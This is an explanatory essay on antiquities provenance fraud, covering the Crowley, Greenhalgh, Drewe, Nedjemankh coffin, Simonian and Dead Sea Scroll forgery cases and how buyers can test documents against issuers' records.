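In October 2022 Andrew Crowley, from Gloucestershire in England, asked Sotheby's to sell three stone figures from the Cyclades, a group of Greek islands. Each was about 30 centimetres tall and, if genuine, at least 3,000 years old. He also offered a "stargazer", a type of small ancient figure from Anatolia with its head tilted back. Crowley said he had inherited them from his grandfather, who had made a fortune in the United States and retired to England.

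The proof of purchase was a set of invoices dated 1976. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, writes that they were addressed to a John Crowley and came from the firm of K. J. Hewett, a London dealer who had worked with Sotheby's in the 1950s and 1960s. Using a known dealer's name made the story more believable but also riskier, because people at an auction house might remember him or have some of his real paperwork.

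According to the Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit*, Sotheby's specialists noticed inconsistencies in the sculptures and suspected that the documents were false. The auction house's lawyers called the police. Forensic scientists then examined the invoices, which were supposed to look like typewritten sheets on a dealer's embossed notepaper:

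- A modern printer had produced the text, using technology that was not in widespread use in the 1970s.
- The typeface was too recent. Detectives traced its designer in the United States and, with the FBI's help, obtained a statement that nobody had used it before 2001.
- Someone had drawn the embossed logo with a pen or an artist's tool. A real one would have come from a stamp.

Pryor's newspaper also checked who had lived at the address on the invoice, 23 Ashley Gardens in London, and found no John Crowley registered there in 1976.

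Sotheby's invited Crowley to a meeting, and police arrested him outside its front door on 27 July 2023. He pleaded guilty to fraud by false representation in February 2026. On 22 May the judge gave him a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years. He therefore did not go to jail, although the headline on Pryor's article suggests he did. He also had to do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay £1,630 in costs.

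The value of the fraud was harder to establish. The police say the statues could have sold for up to £500,000. V2 Radio's *Fraudster sentenced after trying to sell bogus ancient statues with fake papers* reports that prosecutors valued the four pieces at about £680,000 if real, and that the judge halved that figure because it depended on several hypotheticals.

Experts for the police thought the figures were modern, and the defence offered no evidence against this. But Pryor reports that the judge seemingly accepted that Crowley believed they were ancient. If Crowley did believe this, he forged a history for objects he thought were real. He was convicted over the paperwork, and the conviction would have stood even if the figures had been genuine.

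The typeface was the best evidence for a court, but the investigation began because the figures looked wrong to specialists. If they had looked right, it is not clear that anyone would have examined the invoices so closely.

Art Law & More's *Fraudster forged provenance documents in a Poundland notebook* describes an earlier London case in which Aleksander Ribnikov, whom police arrested in February 2017, offered an auction house a fake Greek bowl with a record of its purchase in 1987. The paper exposed the forgery, because the record was written in a discount-shop notebook made after 2013. Ribnikov received a two-year suspended sentence.

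### What survives in a scan

Investigators could identify the printing method, the drawn logo and the age of Ribnikov's notebook only because they had the physical documents. An ink test would also require the originals. A buyer who receives a scan by email loses most of this evidence, although a very good scan may still hint at the printing method.

Other signs survive copying. The Getty's specialist worked entirely from photocopies and still found the postcode, the bank account and the signs of assembly. Crowley's typeface and address would also have been visible in a scan.

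| Sign | Case | Needs the original sheet? | Could careful AI software avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern printing | Crowley | Yes | Doesn't arise if the buyer accepts a scan |
| Drawn logo | Crowley | Mostly | Doesn't arise if the buyer accepts a scan |
| Age of the paper | Ribnikov | Yes | Doesn't arise if the buyer accepts a scan |
| Typeface too recent | Crowley | No | Usually |
| Postcode too recent | Getty | No | Yes, since the date is public |
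| One typewriter for several writers | Getty | No | Yes |
| Wrong resident at an address | Crowley | No | Only if old registers are searchable |
| Bank account opened too late | Getty | No | Not reliably, since the bank's records are private |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody has run the experiment. It assumes software that looks up facts before it writes. A system that doesn't, or a careless person using one that does, would still make mistakes like those in the Getty letters.

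The main distinction in the lower half of the table is between public and private facts. Anyone can find out when a country introduced its postcodes, so a forger can check a letter with the same software a buyer would use and correct it before sending it. But only a bank knows when it opened an account, and only a firm has the ledgers that list its customers. An issuer check therefore works even against a forger with access to everything on the internet, as long as the issuer still exists and nobody has tampered with its archive.

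Anachronisms are much better evidence in documents than in sculpture. A postal service introduces a code on a known day, and a designer can say when a typeface first appeared, but nobody recorded when a Greek sculptor first carved a foot in a particular way. Boardman warned that when scholars say something could only have happened after a certain date, they often mean that "no one has yet recognised it earlier or elsewhere". A single impossible postcode was enough to prove the Langlotz letter fake, whereas a mixture of styles from most of a century did not prove the statue fake.

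### What it means when a letter passes

An anachronism is nearly decisive evidence against a document, but finding none is weaker evidence in its favour. How much weaker depends on how many details the document contains and how often forgers get them wrong.

Suppose a letter has ten details that a buyer can date, a forger gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and the buyer notices every mistake. A forged letter would then pass about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If genuine letters always pass, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9. If software cuts the forger's error rate to 1%, about 90% of forged letters would pass and the ratio would drop to 1.1, so the buyer would learn almost nothing from the same check.

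Real forgeries don't fit this calculation exactly, because one careless person tends to make several mistakes and buyers miss some of them. But the calculation gives a reason to prefer documents full of specific claims. A vague note saying a piece came from an old Swiss collection contains almost nothing a forger could get wrong. The Getty letters were easy to expose because their letterheads included so much detail.

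Photographs have become weaker evidence in the same way. In 1992 Boardman wrote that a photograph of someone making the statue would persuade him that it was a fake. Hoving says that the Italian restorer Pico Cellini claimed to have seen such a photograph. If one surfaced now, scholars would first have to rule out that it was AI-generated, and they would want the negative or the print.

Asking for the original has a similar effect for documents, since it makes the printing, paper and ink testable again and forces a forger to produce a physical sheet for every letter. Crowley and Ribnikov both supplied such sheets, which helped convict them. The seller of the Getty's statue avoided the problem because the museum paid before seeing the originals. Honest families lose old letters too, so a missing original can't prove fraud, but a buyer who has only a scan should treat it as a lead to check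 with the issuer.

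## The Amarna Princess, the Drewe archives and the Nedjemankh coffin: checking papers against records

An issuer check is only as good as the records behind it. The Greenhalgh family, from Bolton in northern England, linked a fake Egyptian statue to a real 1892 sale catalogue whose entries were too vague to prove or disprove the link. John Drewe, a British con man, slipped false papers into the London archives that buyers used to check his pictures. The dealers who sold the gilded coffin of Nedjemankh to New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2017 relied on a forged Egyptian export licence. Egypt could have exposed the forgery if the museum had sent it a complete copy of the licence before buying the coffin.

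### A real sale with vague entries

The Amarna Princess is a 52-centimetre alabaster torso, supposedly of a daughter of Akhenaten, who ruled Egypt in the fourteenth century BCE. Shaun Greenhalgh forged it. His family claimed that an ancestor had bought it in 1892 at the auction of the contents of Silverton Park, the fourth Earl of Egremont's house in Devon.

The auction did take place. *How the entire British art world was duped by a fake Egyptian* (Bailey, 2006) lists three lots in the catalogue that could have been the statue: a draped female figure, a group of five marble statuettes and a group of eight Egyptian figures. None of the descriptions was detailed enough to identify a particular object.

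The Ancient Egypt and Archaeology Web Site acknowledged in December 2004 that the catalogue had no "recognisable description" of the piece. Its writer, in good faith, then filled this gap for the forgers by suggesting that perhaps the earl's family had acquired the torso in Rome and people at the time took it for a classical figure. The site also noted that William Lever, later Viscount Leverhulme, had probably bought one of the mummy cases from the same sale through a shop in Chester, so a real Egyptian object had apparently made much the same journey from Devon to north-west England.

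Angela Thomas, Bolton Museum's Egyptology curator, called the statue's quality "superb" in August 2002. British Museum curators examined it informally in spring 2003, and none questioned it. Christie's handled the sale and negotiated a price of £500,000, and the Inland Revenue approved a tax concession that cut the cost to £440,000. The National Heritage Memorial Fund then gave £360,767 after consulting Jeffery Spencer of the British Museum, who accepted both the carving and the provenance. The National Art Collections Fund, which also relied on the British Museum, added £75,000.

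Five bodies outside Bolton had now backed the purchase, but the weight of their approvals depended on how independent they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the statue was genuine started at 1 to 4 and that each approval was three times as likely for a genuine piece as for a fake. Five independent approvals would multiply the odds by 243 and make a buyer 98% confident. If all five relied on one opinion, the odds would only triple, and the buyer would be 43% confident. The actual approvals fell between these two cases, because Christie's presumably used its own experts but the two largest grants depended on the same museum.

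Bailey writes that the 1892 date also relieved people, because it meant the statue had apparently been in Britain for more than a century and nobody could say that it had recently left Egypt illegally. He thinks they relied too heavily on the provenance without examining it enough. He is also surprised that nobody remarked on the coincidence that a statue from Devon had turned up in Bolton, whose museum had one of the best regional Egyptian collections and was eager to buy.

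### How a second set of fakes exposed the first

On 15 November 2005 Shaun's father, George, delivered three supposedly Assyrian reliefs to the British Museum. Antiques Trade Gazette reports that the museum confirmed them as genuine in a letter dated the next day. The museum wanted to buy one, a scene of a soldier and horses that matched a drawing by the Victorian excavator Austen Henry Layard. The other two went to the auction house Bonhams, at least one with a vague link to the Silverton Park sale.

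Richard Falkiner, an adviser to Bonhams, thought the relief he saw was too freshly cut and in the wrong stone and style. He and Chantelle Waddingham, the head of antiquities, went to the British Museum to look for similar nineteenth-century fakes. There they heard about the match with Layard's drawing, which a book had reproduced in detail in 1991, and asked whether somebody had made the relief from the drawing. The museum then found a mistake in the cuneiform and a modern harness design on the horses.

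Bailey, writing before the trial, says the museum's own keeper, John Curtis, was the first to be suspicious. The trade's version cites the prosecution's papers, but Falkiner was also annoyed that the press had blamed dealers for circulating the fakes. In both accounts, the Assyrian pieces led to the Princess, which had been on show at Bolton for about two years.

Shaun Greenhalgh pleaded guilty to a fraud lasting from 1989 to 2006 and to laundering £410,392 from the statue's sale. He received four years and eight months in prison. The Art Newspaper reported that the statue's funders were awarded £304,000 in compensation.

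The relief matched its record much better than the Princess matched its own. But the drawing was in print, so a forger could work from it. A match with a published record is strong evidence only when nobody could have made the object to match that record.

### False papers inside real archives

Greenhalgh couldn't alter the 1892 catalogue, but Drewe altered the archives he relied on. From 1987 to 1996 he sold paintings by John Myatt as the work of modern artists such as Alberto Giacometti. *When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions*, an article on provenance fraud, explains that Drewe gained access to the archives of the Tate Gallery, the Victoria and Albert Museum and the Institute of Contemporary Arts by posing as a collector and making large donations. He then slipped in false records for Myatt's pictures, so a buyer who checked the archive would find a document that agreed with the seller.

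Suppose, with invented numbers, that an archive holds records for half of the genuine paintings checked there, and that one fake in a hundred matches a record by accident. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If somebody plants papers for one fake in five, the ratio drops to about 2.5. A match becomes weaker evidence for every painting whose history depends on the archive, including those Drewe never touched, but buyers who don't know about the planting will still treat it as strong evidence.

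Drewe also invented an owner, "Len Martin", to support the history of a Giacometti, along with a solicitor's letter that he assembled by cutting and pasting. He set up a company, Art Research Associates, and acted as the archivist who confirmed that his own pictures were authentic, so a buyer who wrote to the company would have been asking the forger. A buyer who checks a document with its issuer therefore needs to find the issuer's address independently and have some evidence that the issuer existed before the sale.

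The scheme failed because similar gallery stickers appeared on two paintings that had supposedly hung in different exhibitions, which led experts to examine everything else Drewe had sold. Both men went to prison in 1999.

Specialists now treat approval from Art Research Associates as a warning sign. Removing planted documents from the archives is harder, because they can look like the genuine ones next to them. Reading rooms traditionally guard against theft, and checking for missing pages doesn't reveal added ones. An archive could detect an added page if it had numbered or photographed every page when the papers arrived. If the only record of a box is "correspondence, 1950s", staff have nothing to compare a suspect page with.

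### The question Egypt never received in full

Nedjemankh was a priest of the Egyptian ram god Heryshef, and his coffin dates from about 150 to 50 BCE. A letter from the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2019) to Egypt's antiquities minister gives the fullest account of its sale. Looters took the coffin from the Minya region in about October 2011 and used a phone to photograph it lying on a blanket, covered in dirt. In 2013 a trader in the United Arab Emirates prepared to ship it to Germany with papers that described it as a gypsum box and lid, made in Turkey and worth €5,000. In May 2016 the Paris dealer Christophe Kunicki and his partner, Richard Semper, offered it to the Met for €4.5 million.

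The dealers supplied a scan of an Egyptian export licence dated 11 May 1971. Three things were wrong with it:

- Its stamp read "A.R. Egypt", for Arab Republic of Egypt. Until September 1971 the country was called the United Arab Republic, and its stamps read "U.A.R."
- It had two dates, 1961 in one place and 1971 in another.
- The line for the signature of the director-general of antiquities was blank.

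A German translation of the document, supposedly from 1977, gave only the 1961 date, while a French one from 2016 gave both dates. Prosecutors concluded that somebody had added the 1971 date in between. The museum could have seen all of this in the scans, and anyone could have looked up the country's name.

The museum did begin to check the licence with its issuer. On 21 December 2016 Janice Kamrin, a curator, asked Yasmin El Shazly, an Egyptian official, whom she should contact about it, and she sent four emails in less than two weeks. On 2 January 2017 El Shazly asked for all the information and pictures. Kamrin asked whether the year and number would be enough, and El Shazly asked for a copy. Three days later, after consulting the museum's lawyers, Kamrin replied that she had only the date and the number, though her superior, Diana Patch, had received a scan in September. Prosecutors found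 no reply from Egypt to that email, or to two later ones asking who had held dealer number 86, which appeared on the licence.

If the museum had attached the scan, Egypt could have checked the licence and the exporter as well as the stamp. Prosecutors found no official record that Egypt had ever authorised the coffin's export. The exporter, Simon Simonian, was not authorised to export under number 86, which belonged to another dealer, Habib Tawadros. Egypt cancelled Simonian's own dealer's licence in June 1971 because he had improperly registered Tawadros's shop in his own name. The cancellation came four weeks after the export licence's supposed date, so it wouldn't have proved the forgery by itself, but it would have given Egyptian officials a good reason to look closely at the rest.

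The sellers' own answers were contradictory. In January 2017 Semper told the museum that 86 was Simonian's number, and a month later Kunicki said that it was Tawadros's. They said that the original licence was lost, then that it was in storage, and the museum never received it. The museum also had three accounts of the current owner:

- According to the licence, Simon Simonian had sold the coffin to a Madame Chatz in Switzerland.
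- Patch understood that Simon's brother Serop, a dealer in Hamburg, was selling it.
- The Art Loss Register, a private database of stolen art, was told that a "Mr. D." in Germany had owned it since 1984.

The register correctly certified that nobody had reported the coffin as stolen, but this meant little because nobody had recorded the coffin before the looters opened it.

A database or catalogue helps more when archaeologists found the object before thieves took it. In 2013 a British Museum curator recognised a granite relief of a Nubian captive in a Christie's catalogue, according to Trafficking Culture's *Egyptian objects sold at Bonhams and Christie’s London in 2013*. The seller said he had inherited it from an uncle who lived in Egypt in the 1940s. But excavators had found it in 2000 in a temple of Amenhotep III, and an Egyptian colleague confirmed that thieves had taken it from a storage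 depot.

The Met had one more chance to check the licence with Egypt. On 15 June 2017 it told Egypt's antiquities minister that it had acquired the coffin. Three days later the head of Egypt's repatriation department asked for a copy of the licence. Patch asked Kunicki which version he preferred, then sent the one with Simonian's name deleted. If Egypt had issued the licence, it would already have had the name. On 6 July the museum signed the transfer agreement for €3.5 million (about $4 million).

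The prosecutors wrote this account to explain why they had seized the coffin, but the emails they quote strongly suggest that the check was inadequate. The Met said in February 2019 that it had received a forged licence and a fraudulent ownership history (Stapley-Brown and Kenney, 2019). It handed the coffin over, and the prosecutors praised its cooperation. Egypt's officials could have helped by answering the questions about the dealer number. But the museum treated their silence as permission to go ahead, when the official who had replied was waiting for an attachment.

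### A German sailor and a Hamburg court

Serop Simonian was also linked to other objects whose papers listed an equally doubtful owner. OCCRP's *The Ancient Egyptian Treasures of a German Sailor Who May Not Have Existed* (2025), from a network of investigative reporters, traces at least seven antiquities said to have belonged to Johannes Behrens. He was supposedly a naval officer from Bremen who collected in the early twentieth century. One of the antiquities was a stone slab, or stele, from the reign of Tutankhamun that the Louvre Abu Dhabi had bought for €8.5 million. According to its papers, Tawadros sold it to Behrens in 1933.

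The French Egyptologist Marc Gabolde became curious about the stele in 2017, after a colleague posted on Twitter that she had never heard of it. He searched public records for Behrens and found nothing. A source in the French investigation said there was no evidence that Tawadros had been in business in the 1930s, although he advertised a shop in the 1950s. The Swiss collector Jean-Claude Gandur, who had paid nearly €1 million for a funerary portrait from the "Behrens collection", couldn't find Behrens either. The lack of records doesn't prove that Behrens never existed, but a naval officer should have left some trace.

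Simonian denies trafficking and says his family collected the objects in the 1970s. French authorities held him for 15 months. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that a magistrate then let him return to Hamburg. Noce (2026) reports in *Alleged antiquities smuggler’s children convicted of money laundering in Germany* that an appeal court later overturned that decision, but that the French case against him now appears to have stalled.

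On 24 August 2026 the Hamburg regional court convicted his adult son and daughter of intentional money laundering, in the first European judgment on the family's dealings. The court had to deal with the Tutankhamun stele, a princess's coffins and a bust said to be of Cleopatra, all sold to Abu Dhabi. Unternehmen-Heute's *Illegaler Handel mit ägyptischem Kulturgut*, a news agency report, gives the details:

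| | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €93,500 | €30,000 |
| Money the court ordered confiscated | about €26 million | about €6 million |
| Sentence prosecutors wanted | 4 years 6 months in prison | 1 year 8 months in prison |

The judges concluded that the objects came from illegal digs and that money from the sales had reached both defendants. They acquitted the son of handling stolen goods as part of a gang, because a family tie to the main suspects did not prove that he belonged to one. Some other charges were too old to prosecute. Both defendants have appealed. ARCAblog's *Keeping It in the Family* (2026) notes that their lawyers had earlier maintained that the two did not know the ownership histories were false.

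Much of this case depended on bank transfers. Noce cites a prosecutor's report that the son billed the Louvre Abu Dhabi €4.5 million in 2014 for the princess's coffins and a portrait, which he called gifts from his grandparents, and that €3.8 million reached his accounts. Banks record who received the money independently of any family gift a forger invents, but usually only investigators can get those records, and usually after the sale.

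### Owners who can't answer

Tawadros and Behrens were useful names because nobody could contact them to check. US prosecutors accused Erdal Dere, the New York gallery owner in the Fortuna Fine Arts case, of falsely naming dead collectors as past owners of antiquities sold from 2015 to 2020. He and his associate Faisal Khan have since pleaded guilty.

A forger is safer naming a real, dead collector than inventing one. A buyer who looks up the name will find a genuine obituary and perhaps a genuine old exhibition catalogue. The German art forger Wolfgang Beltracchi did this with Alfred Flechtheim, a well-known dealer who had died in exile in 1937 and whose collection had been dispersed. Beltracchi put Flechtheim stickers on his paintings and used a 1930s camera to photograph his wife posing as her grandmother.

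Buyers can still ask the heirs, or look for estate inventories and insurance lists. But an honest heir may not know what a grandfather owned, and an object's absence from an incomplete list doesn't prove that he never owned it.

An invented collector is easier to expose when the claims about him are large. According to a letter from 1972, a supposed German-born American named James Brennerman had owned 748 paintings by Jackson Pollock. The International Foundation for Art Research found no trace of him in Germany or the United States, and photographs said to show his Chicago mansion combined a castle in Milan, a Bavarian church and a fountain in Madrid. The number of paintings was suspicious by itself, because it equalled about two-thirds of the works in the standard catalogue of Pollock's art. Antiquities have no such catalogue, since nobody can list what is still underground.

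### When an issuer check works

The issuer has to keep records, control what goes into them and answer questions about them. The Bolton case shows that the record must also describe the object closely enough to tell it from others.

| Claimed history | Record that could test it | Does the issuer answer? | Does the issuer control the entries? | What a full check would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amarna Princess, 1892 sale | Printed catalogue | No reply needed | Yes | Three lots too vague to match |
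| Myatt's paintings | London archives | Yes | No, Drewe added papers | False papers that agree with the seller |
| Nedjemankh coffin, 1971 licence | Egypt's export and dealer records | It asked for a copy | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No licence, and a dealer number the exporter couldn't use |
| Dere's antiquities | Papers of dead collectors | Only through heirs | Varies | Often nothing either way |

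The buyer could have got a clear answer only from the Egyptian records, and only by asking properly. A proper request includes the whole document, with every name and number, because the issuer may recognise a mistake that the buyer wouldn't notice. If the buyer sends only the date and number, an official may confirm that a licence 1145 exists without checking whether it covers this coffin.

A missing record is stronger evidence of forgery when the archive is more complete. If an export office has every licence from 1971, a missing one is almost conclusive. If a flood destroyed half of them, a genuine licence would be missing half the time. Assuming every forged licence is missing, an absence would still double the odds of forgery. Buyers should therefore ask how much of the register survives as well as whether the licence is in it.

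A buyer who refuses to proceed without an answer will sometimes lose a genuine piece because an office is slow. That risk is worth taking for a $4 million coffin, but waiting for an answer is a burden on the owner of a $300 vase, and a ministry that receives thousands of such requests will answer fewer of them. Since 2025 the European Union has moved part of this work to the border by asking importers for evidence in advance.

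### When anyone can add an entry

Trusted websites carried false histories before generative AI. ARCAblog (2019) noted that the Met's page described the coffin as "officially exported from Egypt in 1971". The National Heritage Memorial Fund's *Queen Nerfititi’s daughter seen for first time thanks to NHMF grant* (2003) describes the Princess as privately owned in the North West for more than 100 years, and has no correction. Christie's sold a Roman bowl in 2010 and a Greek marble slab in 2012 as Behrens pieces. Each organisation published what a seller had told it, so nobody had to break into its site.

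Such pages differ from an export register, where the office records its own decision and so knows whether the entry is true. An auction house that prints "Behrens collection" usually knows only that the seller used the name. The catalogues that mention Behrens all depend on the same story, as Gupta's many papers about the same localities did, so they aren't independent support for it.

*When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions* argues that online publication leaves less room for invented histories, because researchers can easily check an artist's life and works. This is true of catalogues whose editors check each entry. Open publication also helped catch people in these cases. The reporters working with OCCRP found three more Behrens objects by searching public auction data, and a tweet started Gabolde's search.

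But those searches worked because the forgers reused details, as Gupta did with his photographs. The same sailor appeared in the histories of at least seven objects, Drewe put similar stickers on two paintings, and the Greenhalghs used the Silverton Park sale again. With generative AI, a forger can easily give each object its own collector, with a family history, a few photographs and a website for a gallery that closed in 1968. Anyone who searched for the collector would then find the forger's website, but no other objects with the same owner.

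The date of an entry then matters much more. Whoever runs a website can put any date on it, so a page dated 1968 proves only that the page exists now. A printed catalogue that several libraries have held for decades is much harder to alter, and an independent web archive can show that a page already existed on a certain day. These records don't prove that the content is true, but they limit when somebody could have invented it.

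Forgers who can't add to old records can still search them, as the Greenhalghs did. Software can read thousands of scanned sale catalogues and pick out lots like "eight Egyptian figures" that would fit almost anything. The useful defence would be a public list of which objects have been matched to which old lots, because a lot can't be the source of more statues than it contained. Sellers and museums would have to publish their claims in full, but the Princess's owner sold through Christie's on condition of anonymity.

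## The Dead Sea Scroll fragments sold after 2002

Most of the "new" Dead Sea Scroll fragments that went on sale after 2002 came with no document that anyone could check, unlike Nedjemankh's coffin, whose licence Egypt could have verified. Buyers had only a seller's word and the name of a well-known dealer family. Leading scholars still published many of the fragments as ancient, and collectors paid large sums for them. In 2020 the Museum of the Bible in Washington accepted that all 16 of its fragments were forgeries, and specialists now generally think most of the others are too. By 2020, false texts had already entered the lists and databases that scholars use to study the real scrolls.

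### A family name in place of a findspot

The genuine scrolls are Jewish manuscripts about 2,000 years old and include the oldest known copies of books of the Hebrew Bible. Bedouin herders found the first of them in 1947 in caves at Qumran, near the Dead Sea. Many passed through Khalil Iskander Shahin, known as Kando, a Bethlehem cobbler turned antiquities dealer. Strictly speaking, most of the real scrolls therefore have no recorded findspot either. But archaeologists later found more fragments in three of the caves, which confirmed where some of the purchased scrolls had come from (Klawans 2025, *The Case for Retraction of Academic Authentications of Forged Fragments*).

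Kando's name was credible partly because of such finds. His son William inherited the reputation, but nobody could confirm the new pieces in the same way. *Fake Fragments, Flexible Provenances* (Justnes 2020) quotes Weston Fields, the director of the Dead Sea Scrolls Foundation, on how scholars authenticated fragments in 2011. If the Kando family said a piece came from Cave 4, Fields said, "that's about the best you can do for provenance."

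William Kando said that his father had moved fragments to Switzerland in the mid-1960s, before both the 1970 UNESCO convention and Israel's 1978 antiquities law. But when the Norwegian collector Martin Schøyen asked the father in March 1993 whether any fragments were left, he answered, "Those days are gone!" Davis, Rabin and colleagues (2017), in *Nine Dubious "Dead Sea Scrolls" Fragments from the Twenty-First Century*, think this reply should have made people doubt the many fragments that followed. In 2002 an American magazine told readers with a scroll for sale to contact Schøyen, and that autumn William Kando began approaching American dealers.

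The reported number of fragments grew from 12 in 2004 to 35 in 2007, more than 50 in 2011, 80 in 2013 and 150 by early 2017, according to figures from scholars and the Dead Sea Scrolls Foundation collected in *Soli Deo Gloria?* (Justnes and Rasmussen, 2017). A family could release an old hoard slowly, so growth alone proves little. More than 85% of the new fragments were biblical (about 64 of 75), compared with about a quarter of the original scrolls. This could have an innocent explanation, since a dealer might sell biblical pieces first because they sell for more, but it fits a forger who knew what buyers wanted.

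In early 2009 Schøyen asked William Kando for fragments of ten named works, including Nehemiah, Samuel, Esther and 1 Enoch, an ancient Jewish book about fallen angels. Within the year he had pieces of five of them. Three of those pieces already existed when he asked, so they were not forged to fill his request. Scholars had published one of the Enoch fragments in 2004, another was on a list of Kando's stock from November 2008, and a picture of the Nehemiah fragment had been online since July 2008. The Samuel, Jeremiah and Proverbs fragments and a third Enoch fragment were not on Kando's list, so the suspicion that they were forged to order is stronger.

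The few ownership histories that existed kept changing. Justnes compared old versions of the Schøyen Collection's web page for a papyrus fragment of Tobit, a Jewish story that some Bibles include. In April 2004 the page listed a private Swiss collection as the owner from 1972 to 2003. By June it listed an American priest, from 1972 to 1995. A 2006 scholarly article dated the collection's purchase to January 2001, although Schøyen has since dated it to September 2003. Justnes suggests that Norway's 2001 ratification of a treaty on stolen cultural objects may have prompted the earlier dates.

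### Sixteen fragments from four sellers

Steve Green, the president of the American craft-shop chain Hobby Lobby and the founder of the Museum of the Bible, bought his fragments in four lots. The Museum of the Bible's *A Journey for the Truth* lists them:

| Seller | Date | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Craig Lampe | November 2009 | 4 (including Exodus and Psalms) |
| Michael Sharpe | February 2010 | 1 (Genesis) |
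| William Kando | May 2010 | 7 (including Jonah and Nehemiah) |
| Andrew Stimer | October 2014 | 4 (Leviticus and three unidentified) |

The four sellers' sources overlapped. Sharpe had bought his Genesis fragment from Kando, and according to Klawans at least two of Lampe's pieces had also passed through Kando's hands. The investigators later found that all 16 fragments were made the same way. Nobody has identified the forger, and the sellers may have been deceived themselves. Kando has denied selling any fakes.

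Brill, a Dutch publisher, released a scholarly edition of 13 of the fragments in 2016. By then one of the edition's editors, the Canadian specialist Kipp Davis, had begun to doubt their authenticity. In April 2017 the Museum of the Bible sent five fragments to Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing. When the museum opened that November, it displayed five fragments with labels saying they had not yet been verified. The institute reported in October 2018 that all five fragments it tested had features inconsistent with an ancient origin.

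The museum then hired Colette Loll, an art fraud investigator, to examine all 16. Her terms were that the museum would have no say in the findings and that her report would be final and public (Greshko, 2020, *'Dead Sea Scrolls' at the Museum of the Bible are all forgeries*). Her team of conservators and scientists unanimously concluded that all the fragments were modern forgeries, and the museum announced the result on 13 March 2020.

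### Handwriting raised the alarm

Specialists suspected the handwriting years before anyone tested the ink. In 2012 the scroll scholar Eibert Tigchelaar wrote in a footnote that some fragments mixed different forms of the same letters, as if "copied by an inexperienced hand from different samples". Christianity Today reports that some of the pieces also looked like the work of unpractised scribes to the scholars who prepared the museum's edition. Letters also bent to follow a fragment's broken edges, which should not have existed when the scribe was writing.

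But the scholars had innocent explanations. The Israeli handwriting expert Ada Yardeni thought the scribes had used worn pens. James Charlesworth of Princeton Theological Seminary, who published a fragment of Deuteronomy, proposed an elderly scribe who still used letter forms learned in youth. Either explanation could be true of a single manuscript, but worn pens came up repeatedly in the 2016 edition, for books that supposedly came from many different scrolls. As with Gupta's fossils, the explanation became much weaker when the same oddity recurred.

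Some of the text appeared to come from modern books. In a Nehemiah fragment, a small mark like the Greek letter alpha follows one Hebrew word. A standard Hebrew Bible printed in 1937 has a raised alpha in the same place, marking a footnote. The mark on the fragment could be a stray, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. *Dead Sea Scrolls scam* (Borschel-Dan, 2017) reported that Davis called the two marks "eerily similar" but did not claim to know how the one on the fragment got there.

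The Enoch fragment published in 2004, by contrast, had a reading that looked too good. It contained an Aramaic word that the scholar Loren Stuckenbruck had proposed a few years earlier to fill a gap in a genuine manuscript, and people congratulated him at the time. The match would be good evidence for the proposed word if the fragment were ancient, but a forger could have read the proposal in print, just as Greenhalgh could have copied Layard's published drawing.

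### What the microscope settled

Loll's team found that the material was wrong too. All but one of the fragments were on leather, which is thicker, bumpier and more fibrous than the parchment of nearly all the real scrolls. One had a row of holes like those in Roman shoes. Chemical traces suggested that someone had removed the hair with lime, a method that scholars have long dated to after the scrolls were made. An animal glue coating the pieces imitated the gluey look of real parchment that has decayed.

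None of this proved that the writing was modern. A forger could have written on 2,000-year-old leather scraps from a Judaean cave, so radiocarbon dating was no help. A fragment at Azusa Pacific University in California, now also under suspicion, was reportedly dated to the first century. A few genuine scrolls may also have been treated with lime. And the team found no anachronistic materials apart from those that conservators had added, according to *Loll et al. 2019* (2020), a summary of the report on the specialist blog Old Testament Textual Criticism.

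The strongest evidence of forgery was that the writing came after the damage and mineral deposits on the leather. Microscopy showed that ink had pooled in cracks, run down torn edges and covered the deposits. One of Schøyen's fragments had grains of what looked like ordinary table salt on it, some of them under the ink. Forgers can hardly avoid this mistake, because they need old leather to pass a dating test, and old leather has usually started to fall apart.

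Emanuel Tov, the chief editor of the 2016 edition, accepted that some of the fragments might be fake, but objected that nobody had done the same tests on undisputed scrolls, so the report identified abnormalities without establishing what was normal. He has a point about the chemistry. Nongbri (2020), in *Forgeries, Inks, and Writing Surfaces*, checked the studies of real scrolls that the report cites and found that, although about 900 scrolls survive, the study of black ink used 11 samples and another, on decay, used nine. A feature such as lime or glue is weak evidence of forgery until researchers know how often genuine scrolls have it.

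The objection is much weaker against the ink evidence. A scribe might write around a flaw in a new skin, but ink applied before the skin broke could not have run down the broken edge. The combination of the missing findspots, the odd script, the apparent copying from printed books and the position of the ink convinced Nongbri. He criticises news coverage that gave the credit to "science". He would like a large database of tests on genuine manuscripts, although he notes that forgers could use it as a guidebook.

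### What publication added

The fragments gained much of their authority, and probably much of their price, from scholarly publication. The Israeli scholars Esther and Hanan Eshel were advising an American exhibition when they received a photograph of the Enoch papyrus in March 2004. In early May they submitted an English article on it and five other fragments. They wrote that the papyrus was "undoubtedly found at Qumran", although they had not yet seen it in person. They also assigned the other five to particular scrolls from particular caves, which gave each a findspot that no finder had reported.

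Esther Eshel told Borschel-Dan that in those years there "wasn't the option of forgery" among scroll fragments. She said forgery became worthwhile later, when prices for small pieces reached $800,000.

Buyers treated agreement between experts and sellers as confirmation that fragments were authentic. In July 2009, buyers from a Baptist seminary in Texas met the Eshels in Jerusalem and found that the Eshels' list of fragments matched William Kando's exactly. An account of the purchases calls this a crucial first step in authenticating the fragments. But Fields had been sending Kando's list to potential buyers since the previous November, so both lists probably came from the same source.

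Some scholars were much closer to the trade. Justnes and Rasmussen say that Charlesworth and Fields marketed the fragments, and that without such scholars there would hardly have been a market. Before a 2016 conference in Norway on forged manuscripts, Fields advised a scholar not to mention William Kando's name because it could endanger a $200 million deal. Charlesworth told Greshko that he used to tell Bedouin a scrap was worthless because it had no writing, and so had "inadvertently suggested how to make it valuable".

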